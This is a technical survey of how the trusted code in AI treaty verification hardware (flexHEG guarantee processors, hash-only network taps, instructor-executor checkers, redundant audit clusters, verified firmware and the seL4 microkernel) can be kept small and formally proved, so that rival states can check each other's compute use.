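# Minimizing and Formally Verifying the Trusted Code in AI Treaty Verification Hardware

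## The trusted code in AI treaty verification hardware

AI treaty verification hardware is equipment that would sit on or beside the chips that train and run AI models, and would let one state check whether another is keeping an agreement about AI. Such an agreement might cap the computing power used for a single model, or require a safety test before a large training run. The *trusted code* is all the firmware, software and programmable logic that could break the treaty guarantee if it failed or were malicious. Security engineers call it the trusted computing base. "Trusted" means only that both states would rely on the code, not that it deserves their trust, and a rival state is unlikely to accept the developer's word that it does.

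Proposals start with the chips because computing power is easier to check than data or algorithms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs need infrastructure that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and the amount of arithmetic is a measurable proxy for what a model can do. This arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But developers supply those figures themselves, and Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical means of checking them.

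Self-reporting may be tolerable inside one country, where a regulator can demand records, but it is much less useful between rivals. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay in the loop on major military AI decisions, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In the same month, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) judged in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available checking mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. No state has yet installed a treaty device on AI chips at scale.

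### Counting, attesting, licensing and blocking

A device of this kind could *count* the operations that go into a model. It could *attest* to the chip's activity by signing a statement about it with a secret key that never leaves the device. It could also *license* the chip, so that the chip works only while it holds a current permit, and *block* a computation that breaks a rule.

Counting the operations in a training run is difficult because thousands of chips share the work and pass partial results back and forth. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) give an example in which one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each chip keeps a single running total, the first adds the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and reports 5,000 operations instead of 3,000.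 They propose that each device keep a separate entry for every chip that contributed.

Commercial processors already support attestation. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the method. The manufacturer burns a secret number into the chip. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs the list of fingerprints, and a distant party compares the list with the software it expects. The scheme has a root of trust, the first code and keys the device relies on at start-up, which nothing earlier can check. If the secret leaks, the signatures prove nothing, and a flaw in any one layer can undo the guarantee.

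A fault in the trusted code of a device that only provides evidence, by counting and attesting, produces a false statement. If the device also enforces the treaty by licensing and blocking, a fault can stop a data center.

### The flexHEG proposal

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a design for a device that could do all four. David Dalrymple, a computer scientist also known as davidad, came up with the original concept. A 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, described an early version. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues including Dalrymple, described a much fuller one.

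The design has two physical parts. The *guarantee processor* is a small auxiliary processor between the AI chip and the rest of the world. It can read the data and instructions that pass in and out, and it can encrypt and sign what leaves. The *secure enclosure* is a tamper-protected casing around the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the secrets, including the signing key, and optionally blows microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

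The argument for a separate processor is largely about trusted code. Petrie and Aarne point out that such a processor can be smaller, simpler and less performance-sensitive than a full AI accelerator, and that its makers could publish the design without revealing trade secrets. Ansari notes that a single guarantee processor is easier to harden than thousands of small checks spread across a chip, but is also a single point of failure.

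The "flexible" in the name means that the rules can be changed through signed updates. The processor accepts an update only if at least *k* of the *n* authorized parties, which might be states, have signed it. To stop an owner from ignoring new rules, the processor could require a fresh update at intervals, every three months in one example, and otherwise block the chip. Enforcement is optional. The same hardware could instead sign statements such as "this model took less than a given number of FLOP", without revealing the exact figure, and leave the response to governments.

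Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne set 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment, which now looks optimistic. In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering as still needing research and development, and cited an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to build and another four years to deploy widely enough.

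### What each side fears from the same code

Suppose state B (the inspecting party) has negotiated the right to monitor a data center owned by state A (the inspected party). The worst outcome for B is that the monitoring device signs a statement that A is compliant while A trains a forbidden model. B therefore worries about bugs that A could exploit and flaws that A's engineers may have planted. A worries that the device will leak A's models or data, or that B has a hidden command that would switch off A's chips in a crisis.

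These failures are difficult to prevent because they occur in the same lines of code. Code that reads a workload to count it could also copy it, and code that can refuse a forbidden computation can also refuse a permitted one. Petrie and Aarne's design goals require the device to have access to workload data and be able to control the chip, but to contain no backdoor for surveillance or control and no deliberate weakness that lets insiders escape the rules.

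Dalrymple (2025), in the talk *flexHEG*, divided the demands along the standard lines of information security: confidentiality (nobody else can read your data), integrity (nobody can alter it) and availability (nobody can stop you computing). The owner must be able to count on the first two. The governing authority gets a limited power over the third. Dalrymple's requirements, in slightly compressed form, are these:

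- The device must never help anyone to breach the owner's confidentiality or integrity, whatever firmware updates come later.
- Its core functions must work on a machine with no outgoing connection. Data may flow in through a one-way link, for example signals from satellites that let the device establish its location.
- The authority must be able to prevent certain computations whatever the owner tries, even if a foreign government secretly helps. A chip that someone cuts open must end up useless, with its data gone.
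- The device may restrict the owner only under policies that the authority has openly disclosed. There must be no secret lever for shutting down a data center.
- The authorized parties must be able to change the policy fast, perhaps every ten minutes. They must also be able to change who is authorized, and to rule out certain future policies irreversibly.
- The system must scale to clusters of any size at low cost, and its cryptography should withstand quantum computers.

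The list gives each party something to check. It also shows why the phrase "whatever firmware updates come later" matters. The inspected party cannot rely on examining today's code, because a later update might change it.

### Specification, proof and a counter that wraps

People usually gain confidence in code by reading and testing it. A *formal proof* gives stronger assurance. It is a mathematical argument that the code meets its specification on every input the specification covers. A *specification* states precisely what the code must and must not do. A small program called a *proof checker* accepts or rejects the proof.

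The short function below shows the difference. It should pass a workload if its operation count is under one million.

```c
bool compliant(uint64_t operations) {
    uint32_t count = operations;
    return count < 1000000;
}
```

The total arrives as a 64-bit number, but the second line stores it in 32 bits. Thirty-two bits can hold values from 0 to 4,294,967,295, and after that the count starts again from zero. A workload of 4,294,967,301 operations is therefore stored as 5, and the function reports it as compliant.

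Ordinary tests can easily miss this. The function gives the right answer for every value up to 4,294,967,295, so a tester who tries 0, 999,999, 1,000,000 and three billion would find nothing wrong. Random values from the whole 64-bit range would expose this accidental fault fairly soon, because about one in 4,300 of them gives a wrong answer. But an engineer working for one of the parties could deliberately write a function that misbehaves on a single chosen input out of 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

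A proof covers all the inputs at once. The specification here is that, for every *n* from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, the function returns true exactly when *n* < 1,000,000. Any such *n* equals 2³² × *q* + *r*, where *r* is the remainder that fits in 32 bits. The function tests whether *r*, rather than *n*, is below a million. This gives the right answer when *q* is zero, because *r* then equals *n*. When *q* is 1 and *r* is 5, the function returns true even though *n* is over four billion, so no valid proof exists, and trying to write one reveals the bad input. If the programmer stores the count in 64 bits instead, the function's test matches the specification and the proof takes one line.

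Formal verification also suits rival states because neither needs to trust the person or AI system that wrote the proof. Each can choose its own proof checker and run it on the published code, specification and proof.

A proof only guarantees that the code meets its specification, as the corrected function also shows. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second fills a 64-bit counter in about five hours. If the counter then wraps around to zero, the corrected function receives a small number and reports "compliant". The device is wrong even though the theorem still holds, because the specification takes the total as given and doesn't cover how it was counted. Petrie and Aarne allow 12 bytes (96 bits) for each chip's count, which would last about two and a half million years at that speed. The specification also doesn't require secrecy. A version of the function that quietly sent every count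 to the other side would satisfy it, so the inspected party needs additional clauses to protect its secrets.

Dalrymple claims that HACMS, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA that ran from 2013 to 2017, showed that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs. He explicitly excludes attacks on the supply chain and the physical hardware. His claim seems right for the kinds of bug that a specification rules out, but formal methods do not help with a property that nobody thought to include in the specification.

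### Code that stays fixed and rules that change

Auditors want the trusted code to be small, so that they have less to read and prove, and they want it never to change. Any change to the code also changes its fingerprint, and the machine no longer holds the version they approved. If a new rule arrived every ten minutes, auditors would not have time to examine each one.

Treaty designers have good reasons to want trusted code that can be updated. Ansari reports that the computing power behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a limit that looks sensible at signing would be off by a factor of 16 after two years and about 65,000 after eight. Updates are also needed to fix security holes. Petrie and Aarne consider a minimal fallback version that no authority could revoke, which would reassure owners, but its major drawback is that nobody could patch a security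 hole in it without the users' cooperation.

The proof for the corrected counter works for any limit, so the parties could raise the limit from a million to a billion without proving anything again. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a parameter within an agreed range might need fewer signatures than changing the whole system. A new kind of rule, however, usually requires new code.

Dalrymple's original vision would have dealt with this by restricting the updates themselves. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early devices could do so. The designers would need a formal language for rules, exact definitions in that language of terms such as "backdoor" and "phoning home", and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can update and is correct from the first day. The language would have to be general enough for rules that no one has thought of yet, and simple enough for people to reason about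 what those rules might do.

### Whether rivals need a device they both trust

Researchers disagree about whether two hostile states could ever accept the same device. One camp, which includes the flexHEG proposal, expects that they could, given enough work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) considers it possible for states that make a serious effort to verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years, using narrow-purpose hardware and a mutually verified data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls strong flexHEG mechanisms "highly desirable" and expects the secure processor and the tamper-proof enclosure to be the hard parts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) includes "mutually vetted devices" among six layers of checking but warns that many of the technologies do not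 exist yet or have never faced a serious attack.

The other camp wants to avoid the need for a jointly trusted chip. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a design in which each side relies on its own processors and can observe what the other side's processors send out. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* goes further and recommends giving low priority to building processors that two rival states could both trust. Each party would still have its own trusted computing base, so the trusted code would be split into two smaller pieces with different owners.

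## Deciding which parts must be trusted

The trusted code of a treaty device can run to a few thousand lines or to many millions, depending on where its designers draw the boundary between trusted and untrusted parts. To draw it, they can list the failures that would break the agreement for either side and trace every component that could cause each one. They can then change the design so that fewer components could cause these failures, usually by having something simpler check a component's output or by removing the cable through which it could cause the failure.

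An obvious design for a monitor is a server inside the data center that reads a copy of everything entering and leaving an AI cluster, reruns some of the work on its own AI accelerator, decides whether the work complied, and sends its verdict abroad. The monitor must not falsely report compliance, leak the owner's data, or shut down the owner's chips. A flaw in the network card, operating system, accelerator, driver, math libraries or screening program could cause a false report of compliance. Any of these components could also leak data, because each handles readable data in a machine with a cable to the outside. None of them could shut down the cluster, because the server only reads a copy, so the designers don't need to prove anything about shutdowns.

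Each party has its own list of parts it must trust. If the inspecting party's engineers built the server, that party might accept every part of it, while the inspected party would accept none. A part that only one side relies on (a *unilaterally trusted* part) has to satisfy only that side's experts. Designers therefore try to shorten each list and keep complicated parts from appearing on both.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (FlexHEG, 2025) describes a design in which neither state has to trust the accelerator, though both must still trust a guarantee processor. An "Interlock" gives this processor direct access to the accelerator's data path, so it can check the work without relying on the accelerator's internal operation. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute,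 tries to avoid any digital component that both states must trust. It combines fixed-function taps, small checkers that direct untrusted machines, and devices from rival suppliers. It cites an older processor design, TrustGuard, as a precedent for holding back output until a checker has approved it.

### Taps that only hash

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps to keep records for regulators and police. In Cankaya's design, the tap computes one hash for each group of network packets, signs it and sends it to the inspecting party. The inspected party keeps the readable data and, if later asked about a hash, must produce data that gives the same hash.

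The tap consists of fixed circuits and runs no software. It reads the packet headers only far enough to find the contents, which it never interprets. Other machines later do more complicated work, such as finding where one AI answer ends and the next begins. The drawback is that a hash does not show whether it covers a chat reply or a file download. The inspected party can supply a *manifest* listing which hashes cover which objects. Nobody has to trust the manifest, because an audit can compare it with the data.

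The circuits can be small. In the gateway paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Cankaya and colleagues suggest building them on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. They estimate that twelve copies of a standard hash circuit would process about 410 gigabits a second and take up roughly 13% of a chip costing about $4,000.

The paper also requires that the inspected party be able to recompute every hash the tap sends out. A *passive splitter*, which can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together so that light passes into both, gives the inspected party a copy of the outgoing signal. That party hashes its own record of the traffic and compares the results, so any extra data in the message would show up as a mismatch. The tap may not add a timestamp, because the last digits could carry a hidden message. Instead, each party records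 when a hash arrives. The hash then passes through a relay that the inspected party controls. The relay sets the time at which the hash is sent on, which stops the tap from signaling through small delays. The inspecting party's hash processor checks a split copy of the relay's output to confirm that the relay changed nothing.

Recomputing a hash shows whether it is correct, but a correct hash can still reveal the data it was computed from. Some AI services send their answers one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time in a standard wrapper. If the vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, an inspecting party could hash every possible wrapped token in advance and look up each hash it receives. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, enough to recover meaningful text of fewer than about seven tokens. They recommend putting at least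 ten tokens in each wrapper or hashing many packets together. Even a flawless tap would leak text in this way, so the inspected party has to examine the hashing rule as well as the circuits.

The gateway device also needs an active warden, a component that stops the data center's owner from hiding messages in packet headers or timing. The warden overwrites the free header fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Whoever chose the random numbers could signal with them, so each party commits to a secret value, both then reveal their values, and the device combines the two. The warden is much more complicated than the hash circuit because it has to store about 200 bytes for every open connection and adjust numbers in the packets going both ways. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet built one in FPGA logic, and the most advanced version so far is a reprogrammed network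 switch. The real traffic passes through the warden, rather than a copy, so a faulty warden could cut off the cluster, and the inspected party must again count a shutdown among the possible failures.

### Small checkers that direct untrusted machines

To check a claimed AI computation, the inspecting party usually has to run it again, and this takes a powerful accelerator that is too complicated to prove correct. Cankaya splits the job between an *instructor*, a minimal trusted checker, and an *executor*, an ordinary accelerator that nobody needs to trust. Suppose the inspected party claims that a certain model turned a certain prompt into a certain array of numbers. The check goes like this:

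1. The instructor receives the whole claim, both the inputs and the output.
2. It passes the inputs to the executor and withholds the claimed output.
3. The executor runs the model and returns its result.
4. The instructor compares this result with the claim.

A compromised executor with access to the claimed output could send it back. Cankaya argues that without that access, the executor can pass only by doing the computation.

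This means the inspecting party no longer has to trust the accelerator, its driver or the math libraries to prevent false verdicts. The instructor only compares bits, manages memory and checks signatures on programs, which are simple enough tasks to verify formally. The executor must still be trusted not to leak, because it handles the model and the customer's data, so the design seals it in a room with tightly controlled cables.

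Withholding the output may not be enough. The inspected party supplies the settings for the rerun at audit time, when it already knows which answer it needs. If it had also tampered with the executor, it could hide the answer in a spare field of those settings for the executor to read. The instructor should accept settings only in a rigid format with no spare fields, and the inspected party should not be involved in supplying the executor.

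### TrustGuard and its Sentry

TrustGuard applies similar checking to every instruction that a processor runs. In *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security*, Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) put a small piece of hardware called the Sentry on the only path between a computer and the outside world. The untrusted processor does the work and sends the Sentry a running record of it. The Sentry repeats each arithmetic operation on its own circuits. It also uses a tree of keyed hashes, whose root it stores itself, to check that nobody has altered the data in memory. Each outgoing message waits in a buffer until the Sentry has checked everything the message depends on.

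The Sentry can be simple because checking a computation takes less circuitry than performing it. A fast processor needs elaborate circuits to guess which instructions come next, reorder them and manage several levels of memory. The Sentry receives the processor's results and checks several instructions in parallel, so it can run at a lower clock speed than the processor.

The prototype took 3,543 lines of Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Zhang and colleagues report a slowdown of under 15%, which matches the best configuration they simulated (14.2%). The slowdown was 15.2% with a slower link between the two chips, and about 30% with a 4 GHz processor and a 1 GHz Sentry. They counted the lines in an FPGA prototype for RISC-V processors, but measured the slowdown in a simulation of a different version of the design, for the ARM family of processors.

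TrustGuard guarantees only that the computer's output comes from correctly running software signed by a trusted authority. If the signed program contains a bug, the Sentry will release the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues also exclude denial of service, physical tampering with the Sentry, and leaks through timing or energy use. The prototype protects a single-core processor, and they judged that giving every core its own Sentry would need too much bandwidth to be feasible. AI accelerators do far more arithmetic in parallel, so in a treaty device the method would suit the small computer that issues the verdict better than the accelerator that reruns the model.

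### Devices from rival suppliers

Someone has to manufacture even a very small checker, and neither state will accept one made by the other. Cankaya proposes using at least three separate clusters, one trusted by the inspecting party, one by the inspected party and one by a third party. The clusters sit in a sealed room in the inspected party's data center. Optical splitters feed them the same inputs, and nothing leaves the room unless their outputs match.

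The clusters must all produce the same verdict before it leaves the room. The inspected party could then get a false verdict of compliance out only by corrupting the inspecting party's cluster as well as its own, and the inspecting party could smuggle out a secret in the verdict only if the other clusters produced the same verdict. Majority voting would not be enough, because the inspected party and a friendly third state could outvote the inspecting party. The drawback of unanimity is that any one cluster can block a verdict.

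The clusters must also not share a flaw. Cankaya asks for independently sourced components and little common code, which is expensive and has rarely been tried in full. An earlier design called SAFER PATH relied on physically different processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip. Even completely separate devices would share a specification, and if it is wrong, they will all give the same wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues consider redundant execution too costly to be attractive outside high-assurance systems such as aircraft and military equipment. Cankaya keeps the cost down by auditing only a small sample of the work, and thinks the audit room could be as small as three server racks.

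### Following one request

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot running in the inspected party's data center. The table follows the question through Cankaya's design and shows what each side still relies on at each step.

| Step | What happens | The inspecting party relies on | The inspected party relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Traffic | The question enters a sealed group of servers, and the answer leaves on the same link. | Guards, sensors and cabling that leave no second way out | The warden, to keep traffic flowing |
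| 2. Hashing | The tap hashes groups of packets without knowing where the question or answer begins. | The tap's circuits and signing key | Physical barriers that stop the tap from sending data by another route |
| 3. Sending | The hashes leave through the inspected party's relay, and both sides see the signal. | The splitter, to reveal any change by the relay | Its own relay and its own recomputation of the hashes |
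| 4. Storage | The inspected party keeps the readable data and writes a manifest. | The hash function, so that no other data fits the same hash | The hash function, so that the hash does not give away the data |
| 5. Challenge | Later, the inspecting party picks hashes at random and sends the list into the audit room. | A choice that the other side cannot predict | A link that carries signals only inward |
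| 6. Disclosure | The inspected party feeds the matching data, the model and the settings to all three clusters. | Splitters that give each cluster the same input | The sealed room, because a rival's machines now hold its secrets |
| 7. Rerun | Each cluster rebuilds the question and answer, checks the hashes, reruns the model and screens the result. | Its own checker and screening program | Its own checker and screening program |
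| 8. Verdict | The clusters compare verdicts. If they agree, a short result leaves through another relay. | Its own cluster, to reject a false verdict | Its own cluster and relay, to stop anything extra |

The splitters, the one-way link and the sealed room matter to both parties and contain no logic. Cankaya argues that both sides can inspect such parts, with a microscope if necessary, and that the parts should be easy to swap so that an inspector can take any of them to a laboratory at short notice. The draft treats every chip as untrusted unless the party relying on it made it domestically, because manufacturers can hide changes in the silicon that even an electron microscope would probably miss.

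An audit can also end without a verdict. The inspected party fails the challenge if it cannot produce data that matches a hash, but if the rerun gives a different answer, the cause could be false settings, a technical fault or a false claim about the work. If the clusters disagree, nothing leaves the room and the parties have to investigate.

### Published sizes, and why they can mislead

Designers often compare trusted code by counting lines. Zhang and colleagues compared the Sentry's line count with those of four open-source processors. Cankaya and colleagues estimated the size of the gateway's hash circuits in *lookup tables*, the basic logic units of an FPGA.

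| Design | Published size | What the count includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustGuard's Sentry | 3,543 lines of Verilog | Circuits that recheck instructions and memory | The program loader, the signed software, the keys and the tools that turn Verilog into a circuit |
| Leon3, a simple processor | 7,270 lines of VHDL | The pipeline and memory system | All software, and any check that memory is unaltered |
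| BOOM, a faster processor | 15,450 lines of Chisel | The pipeline and memory system | The same |
| PUMA, a faster processor | 17,683 lines of Verilog | The pipeline and memory system | The same, and floating-point arithmetic |
| IVM, a faster processor | 22,827 lines of Verilog | The pipeline and memory system | The same, and floating-point arithmetic |
| Gateway hash circuits | About 5,500 lookup tables for one, 66,000 for twelve | Hashing only | The warden, the random numbers, the relay and the signing |

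Cankaya gives no size for the instructor or the screening software. The screening software could be the largest item, because some versions of the design use an AI model to judge whether a customer's request was forbidden.

The figures are only roughly comparable, because Chisel usually needs fewer lines than Verilog for the same circuit, and lines of code and lookup tables measure different things. Still, BOOM has about 4.4 times as many lines as the Sentry and uses about four times as many lookup tables, so line count seems to be a fair guide to circuit size, though a weaker guide to how much someone has to trust.

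Interfaces matter because attackers work through them. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) discusses commercial *trusted execution environments*, which are protected areas inside ordinary processors. It cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits. The audit stressed vulnerabilities that arise when settings such as feature flags, environment variables and launch arguments affect a program but are missing from its fingerprint. A 1,000-line program that depends on many outside settings can be harder to examine than a 3,000-line program with a single input.

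A small open-source monitor on a commercial processor still depends on the vendor's keys and on its unpublished firmware, whose lines nobody outside the company can count. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify a new key, as the vendor can, could in principle produce valid attestations for any software without having the chip. That would defeat the scheme, and a line count wouldn't reveal the risk.

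*Privilege*, meaning what the code is allowed to do, matters as much as length. A small operating system kernel such as seL4, which has a formal proof, controls everything that runs above it, while a much longer program confined by that kernel can do little harm. An attack called PlunderVolt used an interface for tuning a processor's voltage and speed to cause errors that revealed secret keys. Gloria Z describes a gap that needs no bug. The *hypervisor*, the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones, could run a compliant virtual machine that attests truthfully and a second one that does forbidden work. The treaty would then fail even if the attested code were tiny and correct. In a data center of 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1% of the capacity would be enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in under four months.

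### Where the complexity goes

Redundancy takes complicated chips out of the trusted set, but adds comparisons, guards and arguments about mismatches. Commenters on the draft version Cankaya posted online raised this objection, and the draft concedes parts of it.

The comparisons need repeatable results. AI chips round their arithmetic, and the result can depend on the order in which they add numbers. One commenter called bit-exact repetition a "stack-wide re-engineering nightmare", because one unpredictable component would break it and any software update might too. Cankaya, who had tested this, replied that repeated runs under fixed conditions normally agree, at least when a finished model answers questions. The inspected party would have to record the chip type, the exact model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only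 the number of requests changes from moment to moment. The commenter accepted the answer for finished models but not for training, which is harder to repeat from a small sample.

If reruns only match approximately, the owner can hide data in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the owner could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way. In a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity, that is about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

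Physical security has to cover whatever the electronics do not. The gateway works only if data cannot get out of the building any other way, including by radio or power line, and the paper leaves that problem to others. Every audit room also needs protection against the inspecting party's own machines. A data center unknown to the inspecting party has no taps, so the design also depends on keeping track of chips, which Cankaya treats as a separate and largely political problem.

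Disputes look like the hardest part. A mismatch could come from cheating, a stray cosmic ray or a bug in the audit software, and the parties can't tell which from the mismatch alone. A device can also fail on purpose to leak information, since withholding a verdict gives the inspecting party one bit. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on faults, beyond which the parties become suspicious. But the draft warns that even a few leaked bits could matter in the audit room, so the limit would have to be extremely low.

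Cankaya defends the design mainly by arguing that a state that cheats on a treaty wants to stay hidden. Unlike an attacker who can keep trying after being noticed, such a state loses if a single attempt is discovered. Cheating is not worthwhile if the probability of detection times the loss from exposure is greater than the expected gain. Random sampling lets inspectors detect cheating with little work. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *n* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so 3,000 checks give the inspecting party a 95% chance of catching a party that falsifies 0.1% of its records, however large the data center is.

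The commenters replied that this works only if an alarm means cheating. Otherwise, a cheater could stay within the normal rate of false alarms and wait for the inspecting party to start ignoring them. This seems right, and the problem grows with the number of checks. If one honest check in a million failed by accident, 3,000 checks a day would produce about one false alarm a year. Cankaya expects the full system to screen millions of workloads a day, which at that rate would produce several false alarms daily. More checks catch smaller violations but also give diplomats more alarms to dispute. Cankaya wants tests to identify the typical false alarms and their causes, and an agreed procedure that always ends in a finding of either error or malice, but does not specify the procedure.

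Even so, redundancy looks like the better choice for rival states in the near term. Both sides know how to inspect guards and glass fibers, but neither can show that the other's chip is free of hidden functions, a problem that nuclear arms control researchers have worked on for three decades. How often honest machines would disagree still has to be measured. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the hardware engineering firm's pilot, which combines network taps with reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A similar setup could start to measure the rate of disagreement.

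## Choosing what the trusted code runs on

Whatever runs underneath a monitoring program becomes part of the trusted code, because a flaw there could alter the program's memory, expose its keys or stop it. A 500-line rule checker running on Linux would rely on tens of millions of lines of code that neither state could realistically examine. Designers can choose from four smaller bases, and one device could use several.

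| Base | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing vendor security firmware | Chips already in data centers, when a treaty is urgent | The vendor's code and keys stay in the trusted code |
| A formally verified kernel | A device with several jobs and changing rules | The proof stops at the kernel |
| Single-purpose firmware with no operating system | One small job that rarely changes, such as starting the device | A bug anywhere can reach everything |
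| Fixed logic on a reprogrammable chip | Simple operations on fast traffic | Every new function needs a new circuit |

### Vendor security firmware

AI chips and server processors already run security firmware that checks other software at start-up and protects keys. Petrie and Aarne expect changes to firmware and software to be the fastest way to add treaty functions to a chip. They estimate that accelerators with new built-in hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace those without it. Many chips also have *secure boot*, which accepts only firmware with the manufacturer's signature, and *rollback protection*, which stops the owner from reinstalling an older version with a known flaw. But auditors may struggle to confirm what firmware does on a proprietary chip.

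Publishing firmware source code helps, but proving the firmware correct is still difficult. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) let a cloud customer run a virtual machine that the cloud operator's software cannot read. The TDX module, firmware whose source code Intel has published, enforces this separation by checking each request from the operator's software. *From Benchmarks to Proofs* (Huang, 2026), Intel's account of its attempts to verify the module, calls formal verification of real firmware "a significant research challenge, not a solved problem".

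Intel worked with LMU Munich and National Taiwan University on 22 of the module's interface functions. The team turned them into 418 checks and ran six automatic verification tools on them. Together the tools solved 59% of the checks, leaving about 170 that none could solve. Many of these failures occurred because firmware often treats the same bytes as a number in one line and as a set of hardware flags in another, and most of the tools either cannot process such code or silently misinterpret it. Silent misinterpretation would be worse for a treaty, because the tool could then prove something about a program that differs from the one on the chip.

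Correct functions can also fail in combination. Creating a protected virtual machine takes several calls in a fixed order, and Intel and Princeton University checked eight such sequences, covering 25 functions. They first proved a short summary of what must hold before and after each function runs, then checked each sequence using only the summaries. All eight checks succeeded, whereas without summaries each exceeded a two-hour limit. The proofs cover only selected properties, and Huang lists behavior on several processor cores as future work.

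NVIDIA changed the programming language instead. After a trial in 2018, it began writing some of its security firmware in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language with its own proof tool. SPARK restricts the uses of pointers that proof tools for C can't handle. The programmer writes conditions that must hold before and after each procedure, and the tool tries to prove that they hold and that the code is free of errors such as reading past the end of an array. A rival state would need the source code to repeat the proofs, and NVIDIA has not published most of this firmware.

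Vendor firmware therefore suits an interim agreement, in which the parties temporarily accept the manufacturer as a third party, but it is a poor permanent basis for a treaty between the manufacturer's home state and a rival.

### Firmware without an operating system, and fixed logic

A device with a single job may not need an operating system. One program starts when the power comes on, controls the whole processor and never loads anything else. Leaving out the operating system removes a large body of code, but also the barriers it would put between functions. If the same program reads update files and holds the signing key, a bug in the code that reads the files could expose the key.

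Such firmware is therefore best kept very short. The first code that runs at start-up is the natural candidate, since it must run before any operating system does. Gordon et al. (2025) used Verus, a proof tool for Rust, to prove a key property of existing root-of-trust code, although its programmers had not written it with proofs in mind.

Fixed logic also removes the software, as in the hash-only network taps described earlier. An attacker who sends malformed traffic has no running program to take over. But an FPGA's circuits stay fixed only if nobody can replace the configuration file that sets them up, and auditors also have to consider the vendor's tools that produced that file. A new monitoring rule could require a new circuit and another audit.

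Engineers can combine the options by configuring an FPGA as a small processor with a published design and running a verified kernel on it, so that auditors can examine the processor as well as the software.

### What seL4 does

A *kernel* is the part of an operating system that has full control of the processor. A *microkernel* keeps only the functions that cannot safely run anywhere else. The best-known formally verified microkernel is seL4, which has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, according to Heiser's overview *seL4* (2026). Heiser's research group at UNSW Sydney created the kernel. seL4 gives each program its own protected memory, shares out processor time, delivers hardware signals and lets programs exchange messages. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside the kernel as ordinary programs.

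A program on seL4 can use an object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a *capability* for it. A capability is a token that identifies one object and lists what the holder may do with it. The kernel stores the tokens itself, so a program cannot forge one. A program can pass on a copy with the same or fewer rights, and the owner can later revoke every copy.

Capabilities prevent a mistake called the *confused deputy*. Suppose a logging service is allowed to write to any file, and a hostile program asks it to write a log entry over the file that holds the treaty rules. A system that checks only the service's rights would allow this. With capabilities, the hostile program has to hand over its own permission to write to that file, which it doesn't have.

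Memory works the same way. After start-up, seL4 passes all free memory to a first program, which divides it among the others. A program must supply the memory for any object it has the kernel create. A hostile component therefore cannot use up the memory that the signing component needs.

### From specification to C code

The seL4 proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The *abstract specification* gives the permitted results of every kernel call without specifying how to compute them. The *executable model*, which began as a Haskell program, specifies the data structures and algorithms. The third description is the C code, which the compiler turns into machine instructions.

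In the original abstract specification, the kernel's scheduler could pick any program that was ready to run. In the executable model, it takes the first one in the highest-priority queue. The C code finds that program by following pointers in memory.

The links between these descriptions are *refinement* proofs, which show that the more detailed description never does anything that the more general one forbids. To prove this, researchers define a relation R, where R(*a*, *c*) means that the detailed state *c* represents the abstract state *a*. They then show:

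> If R(*a*, *c*) holds and a kernel call takes *c* to *c*′, the specification allows a step from *a* to some *a*′ for which R(*a*′, *c*′) holds.

The same argument applies to the next call, so no sequence of calls can put the C code in a state that the specification rules out. Auditors who accept the proof can study the specification instead of the C code. Isabelle/HOL, which checks the proof, relies on a small core to decide whether each step is valid.

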